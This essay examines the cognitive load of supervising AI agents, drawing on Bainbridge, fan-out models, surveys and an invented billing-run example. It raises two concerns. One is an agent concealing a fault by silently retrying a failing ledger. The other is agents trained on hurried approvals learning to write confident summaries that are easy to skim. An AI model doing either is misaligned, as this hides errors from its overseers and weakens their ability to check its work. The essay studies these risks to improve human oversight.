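Even if the employee is answerable for the 40 customers, they may not check the work. According to Bainbridge, vigilance studies found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also stop monitoring an automatic system effectively when it has worked acceptably for a long time.

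An employee who stops checking has less cognitive load but takes on more risk, which can be sensible when faults are rare. Suppose a faulty run costs €400 if nobody catches the fault, and an employee who checks catches it 60 per cent of the time. Each check takes four minutes, which costs €4 at €60 an hour. If one run in 50 goes wrong, a check prevents €4.80 of expected harm and is just worth making, but if only one in 500 does, it prevents €0.48 and costs more than it saves.

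If a good display cuts the check to 30 seconds, which costs €0.50, checking is clearly worthwhile for the less reliable agent and roughly breaks even for the more reliable one. Poor visibility makes checking expensive, but it raises cognitive load only for people who respond by spending more attention, not for those who check less.

A very reliable agent may therefore need little watching, provided its failures are cheap. But if a rare failure deletes a database and costs €100,000, the same check on the more reliable agent prevents €120 of expected harm.

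### Remembering, guessing and checking by hand

An employee who can't see the ledger during the billing run might remember that it still needs checking, or guess that it is working because it worked last week. Checking by hand after the stop would mean looking up 30 customers in each of four systems. Those 120 lookups would take half an hour at 15 seconds each.

Bainbridge explains why it is hard to step into a process one hasn't been following. Operators who control a plant by hand keep in mind their predictions and decisions about it, which are more useful than the raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. People who have only been monitoring an automatic system don't have this picture, so if they must act quickly, they do so with very little information. An employee who gets an alert about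 customer 23 while writing something else is in much the same position.

But people don't have to keep track of everything they can't see, because software can monitor some of it. With the automatic ledger check described earlier, the employee doesn't need to remember or guess anything about the ledger while the entries go through.

Bainbridge thought automatic alarms were essential for rare faults, but she also asked who would notice when the alarm itself stopped working. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. A billing agent could hide a fault this way if it kept retrying a failing ledger without reporting the errors. The run would keep slowing down, and nobody would know why until the ledger stopped accepting entries.

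### More information can also add load

Some evidence suggests that good displays reduce load. Bainbridge cites a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues in which operators with coherent information about their process tended to have less stress, lower workload and better health. These were correlations, and plants with coherent displays may be better run in other ways. More recently, people reported less mental demand when using AgentGUI than when using an ordinary dashboard.

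Constantly monitoring an agent seems to be a burden in itself. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), users were more satisfied with an agent that involved them only when needed than with one they had to monitor constantly. Their interventions had averaged only about 24 seconds in one setting and 14 in another. However, they were neutral about whether the agent had helped them finish sooner.

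In *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, Simões-Marques (2026) argues that when an agent takes over the work, the user's load shifts to monitoring, which people can't sustain for long. He proposes an interface that links the agent's low-level actions to their purpose. But he also cites a review by Romeo and Conti in which complex explanations, meant to help users understand an AI system, increased their cognitive load. Bainbridge similarly warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators.

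A display therefore reduces load by showing what the person needs to know at that moment. Bainbridge recommended that operators shouldn't have to switch between displays while making a single decision. For the billing run, that means putting each customer's credit and ledger entry in the same row. A fifth window that streams every tool call would increase observability, but probably also load.

Low cognitive load can have drawbacks too. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better when they have to work out what it means, so Bainbridge wondered whether operators would learn less about a plant from a display they could read without thinking. The experiments with agent traces raise a related concern, because clearer displays increased people's confidence more than their accuracy.

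### The version of the claim that survives

People who keep checking an agent's work to the same standard have a higher cognitive load when that work is hidden than when a display shows them what they need to know. If they stop checking, they take on more risk instead of more load. Their load also doesn't rise if dependable software does the checking for them.

Most of the evidence for even this narrower claim is indirect. A direct test would give people the same runs with and without a joined record, add a secondary task, and plant faults like the ledger's. The researchers would then compare secondary-task scores between groups that caught the same share of faults. Otherwise, a display that led people to stop looking for faults would appear easier to use.

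### Mental fatigue among people who work with AI

Workers' reports suggest that overseeing AI is tiring. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the survey asked whether people had ever experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Among those who used AI, 14 per cent said yes. They described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

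In *'AI brain fry' is real*, Rogelberg (2026) writes that people whose AI work needed more oversight reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. Among workers with "brain fry", 34 per cent intended to leave their company, compared with 25 per cent of those without it.

These figures are weak evidence about agents whose work is hidden. Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text that a language model wrote, and her example of low oversight is an agent completing administrative tasks. If those examples are typical, the most tired workers were often reading output they could fully see, and delegating to an agent was less tiring. The survey doesn't seem to have compared good displays with poor ones.

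The question about fatigue also specifies a cause, so someone with a demanding job, a bad manager and three AI tools has to decide how much of their tiredness comes from the tools. Jobs that need a lot of AI oversight may have been more tiring to begin with, and people who already want to leave may describe everything about their work more harshly. Self-reports are good evidence of how people feel, which matters if exhausted employees resign, but not of whether people missed more errors or what would have helped.

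Workers in the survey reported less of this fatigue when managers gave them training and support, and AI that replaced routine tasks could also reduce it. Both findings fit the idea that the way a company introduces AI matters as much as the amount it uses.

Rogelberg also describes an eight-month study of a 200-person US technology company, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. AI tools increased employees' workload, which led to more burnout. Employees processed more information, and the boundary between work and the rest of their lives blurred. Some of the added load was longer hours and more tasks. A better status display wouldn't fix that, and might make it worse if it encouraged people to start another run.

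### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues think the larger problem develops over months. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who rely on AI for long periods get less practice using the judgement and subject knowledge they need to check it. Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial plants. Automation takes away the easy parts of a job and leaves the operator with rare emergencies, which require more skill than routine work. The first automated plants could rely on operators who had once run them by hand, but later operators wouldn't have those skills. In the billing run, an employee who has corrected overcharges for years knows that a credit needs a ledger entry, but a new employee who has only supervised the agent might not.

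Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. But tired overseers approve quickly, especially when an explanation reads fluently. If developers train the agent's next version on those approvals, it may learn, without anyone intending it, to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers would then have even less reason to look closely.

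The argument is reasonable, but much of its evidence comes from situations other than supervising agents. For example, the measurements of brain activity that Mitchell and colleagues cite are from people writing essays with a language model. Their most relevant evidence on agents is largely interviews and self-reports from programmers. A long study of people supervising agents would be needed to show that people's ability to catch errors declines, and to separate that decline from a justified increase in trust as the agents improve.

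They sort their remedies into six groups, some for agent developers and some for organisations that use agents. The billing examples and effects on cognitive load below are illustrations, not findings.

| Group | In the billing run | Likely effect on load |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The employee works out a customer's credit before seeing the agent's figure | Raises it deliberately |
| Decision design | Software checks the ledger entries, and the employee reads only the price clauses | Lowers it |
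| Behavioural monitoring | The company plants a wrong amount in the table of credits and sees whether the employee notices | Raises it slightly |
| Training and exercises | The employee corrects a few overcharges by hand every month | Raises it now, may lower it later |
| Workload and scheduling | A colleague takes over the supervision after an hour | Lowers it for each person |
| Role design | Someone with no target for completed corrections reviews the run | Moves it to another person |

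Several of these remedies raise cognitive load on purpose, so the aim can't be to minimize it. Software could save employees the effort of matching credits by hand across four systems. But working out one credit before seeing the agent's answer is useful effort, because it gives the employee an independent figure to compare. Users may still dislike the extra work, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people like systems less when those systems reduce overreliance.

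Planted errors test attention directly, but Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. A company could limit this loss of trust by planting errors rarely and revealing each one immediately afterwards, so that employees don't blame the agent for it. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that monitoring how people supervise is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data in performance reviews.

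They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't rule adaptation out. They partly accept another objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but argue that no interface can fix a ten-hour shift or give a reviewer expertise they don't have.

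### Supervising several agents

One person can supervise several agents only if each can work alone for a while. Researchers who study robots call the number a person can handle "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich define a robot's neglect time as how long it works acceptably without attention, and its interaction effort as what the person then has to put in to get it going again. If a robot can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, a full cycle lasts 24 minutes and the supervisor is busy for four of them. Six such robots would fill the supervisor's time exactly:

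$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1 = \frac{20}{4} + 1 = 6$$

These numbers and those in the next table are invented. If poor visibility raises the attention needed from four minutes to nine, fan-out becomes 20/9 + 1, or about three, even though the agents are just as capable as before.

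Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction effort into four parts, which help to explain where the extra five minutes might go.

| Part of the interaction | Good display | Poor display |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which run to attend to | 0.5 min | 1 min |
| Working out what is going on in it | 1 min | 5 min |
| Deciding what to do | 2 min | 2.5 min |
| Telling the agent | 0.5 min | 0.5 min |
| **Total** | **4 min** | **9 min** |

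They think working out what is going on probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. They recommend keeping the relevant facts on the screen so the person doesn't have to remember them. Switching also takes longer when the robots differ, because the person has to recall what each can do. An employee moving from a billing run to a recruitment run would have the same difficulty.

A supervisor with six such runs would have no time for anything else, and would fall behind as soon as two runs needed help at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed much worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. At that limit, the supervisor could handle about four runs with the good display and two with the poor one. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in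 a simulation that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity, so fan-out is best read as an upper limit.

Cummings and Mitchell also add the time that a vehicle spends waiting for a person:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1$$

If each run needs four minutes of attention but first waits six minutes because nobody has noticed the problem, fan-out falls from 20/4 + 1 = 6 to 20/(4 + 6) + 1 = 3. Poor visibility can therefore halve the number of runs one person can supervise, even when each run needs no more of the supervisor's attention.

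Their experiment suggests that unnoticed problems are a major cause of waiting. Twelve people, nine of them military officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated drones through two half-hour missions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13. When a drone needed help and the operator didn't realise it (lost situation awareness), the drone waited an average of 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds while the operator worked on its problem and 35 seconds in a queue behind another drone. Including waiting time reduced estimated capacity in the busier mission by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display.

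Cummings and Mitchell recorded lost awareness only when the operator had an unattended problem and was doing nothing else, so the largest delays occurred while people looked idle. This shows that poor awareness can cause delay without any visible increase in work. Their load was not necessarily low, since they may have been thinking hard or searching the screen.

The experiment also compared four displays, including a table of the schedule, a graphical timeline, and one that added warnings about busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them. In the busier mission, people who got the warnings and suggestions lost awareness for longer, and left drones in the queue for longer, than people whose system fired automatically unless they objected within 30 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell found that the first group had fixated on improving the schedule at the expense of the drones. The comparison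 is tentative because only three people used each display, but it is a reason to be careful with dashboards that forecast the supervisor's workload.

Fan-out has other weaknesses when applied to AI agents. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that fan-out assumes ideal switching between robots and ignores false alarms. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) criticises older models as too optimistic, partly because neglect time reflects both the robot's ability and the person's behaviour. For instance, a supervisor who distrusts a robot intervenes sooner, which makes the robot appear less capable of working alone. Slowing a robot down can also lengthen its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle.

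The choice of what counts as acceptable work matters even more. The billing agent handles 22 customers at seven seconds each before the ledger fails, so its neglect time is about two and a half minutes if only finished customers count. Someone who counted attempted actions instead would see no slowdown and could conclude that the agent needs no attention.

Evidence about people supervising several AI agents is still limited. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study ran three tasks at once and often ended up with wrong answers, but nobody ran the same tasks one at a time for comparison. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of parallel AI coding, reports that people used an average of about 3.3 agents with a tool for coordinating and monitoring them, compared with 2.3 without it. That is encouraging for the tool, but people can run more agents without supervising them well.

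### Ranking runs by their need for attention

Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who can have seven agents running, each in its own terminal window. The windows don't make clear how far each agent has got or how its decisions affect the others' work. Adomaitis suggests learning from real-time strategy games, which give players an overview of many moving units and let them zoom in where needed.

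A simpler tool is an attention queue, a list of runs with the one that most needs a person at the top. Olsen and Goodrich compare it with two alternatives for supervising robots. The system could show each robot in turn, which saves the person from choosing but may show a healthy robot while another is stuck. Or it could summarize all the robots and let the person pick, which takes longer as the number of robots grows. A computed ranking avoids both problems if it correctly measures how much each one needs a person.

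A poor ranking can be worse than checking each item in turn. A security system that ranks cameras by movement will keep showing the guard footage of trees swaying on a windy night. If a system ranks robots by least progress, one with a broken wheel will stay at the top even when the best decision is to abandon it. In an office, the same could happen with a run that can't continue until a manager returns from holiday. The user should be able to hide that run until then, with the reason recorded.

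A supervisor could reasonably rank requests for help by how fast the harm grows and how much attention each problem needs. In this invented example, the supervisor receives requests from three runs at the same moment. The first is a larger version of the billing run, with 2,000 customers. The agent leaves the work half finished for between eight and nine customers a minute, and each case costs €7 to repair.

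| Run | Cost of each minute's delay | Attention needed | Cost divided by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing: ledger rejecting entries, agent continuing | €60 | 4 min | 15 |
| Travel: fare rising | €10 | 1 min | 10 |
| Market report: unclear question | €1 | 9 min | 0.1 |

If the costs keep growing at these rates until the employee resolves each problem, handling the runs in order of the last column gives the lowest total, €304. The reverse order costs €949.

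Pausing a run as soon as it joins the queue helps more than ranking it. If the billing agent stops sending credits and emails, its delay might cost only €1 a minute. The employee should then handle the travel run first, which lowers the total cost to €29. The employee also has less reason to rush the billing decision.

The queue should give the reason for each position as well. Olsen and Goodrich note that automatic selection can increase the time people need to get their bearings, because they don't know why the system chose that robot. For the original billing run, the entry could read:

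> The billing run is paused at customer 23, who has a credit but no ledger entry or email. It is waiting for you and the ledger's administrator.
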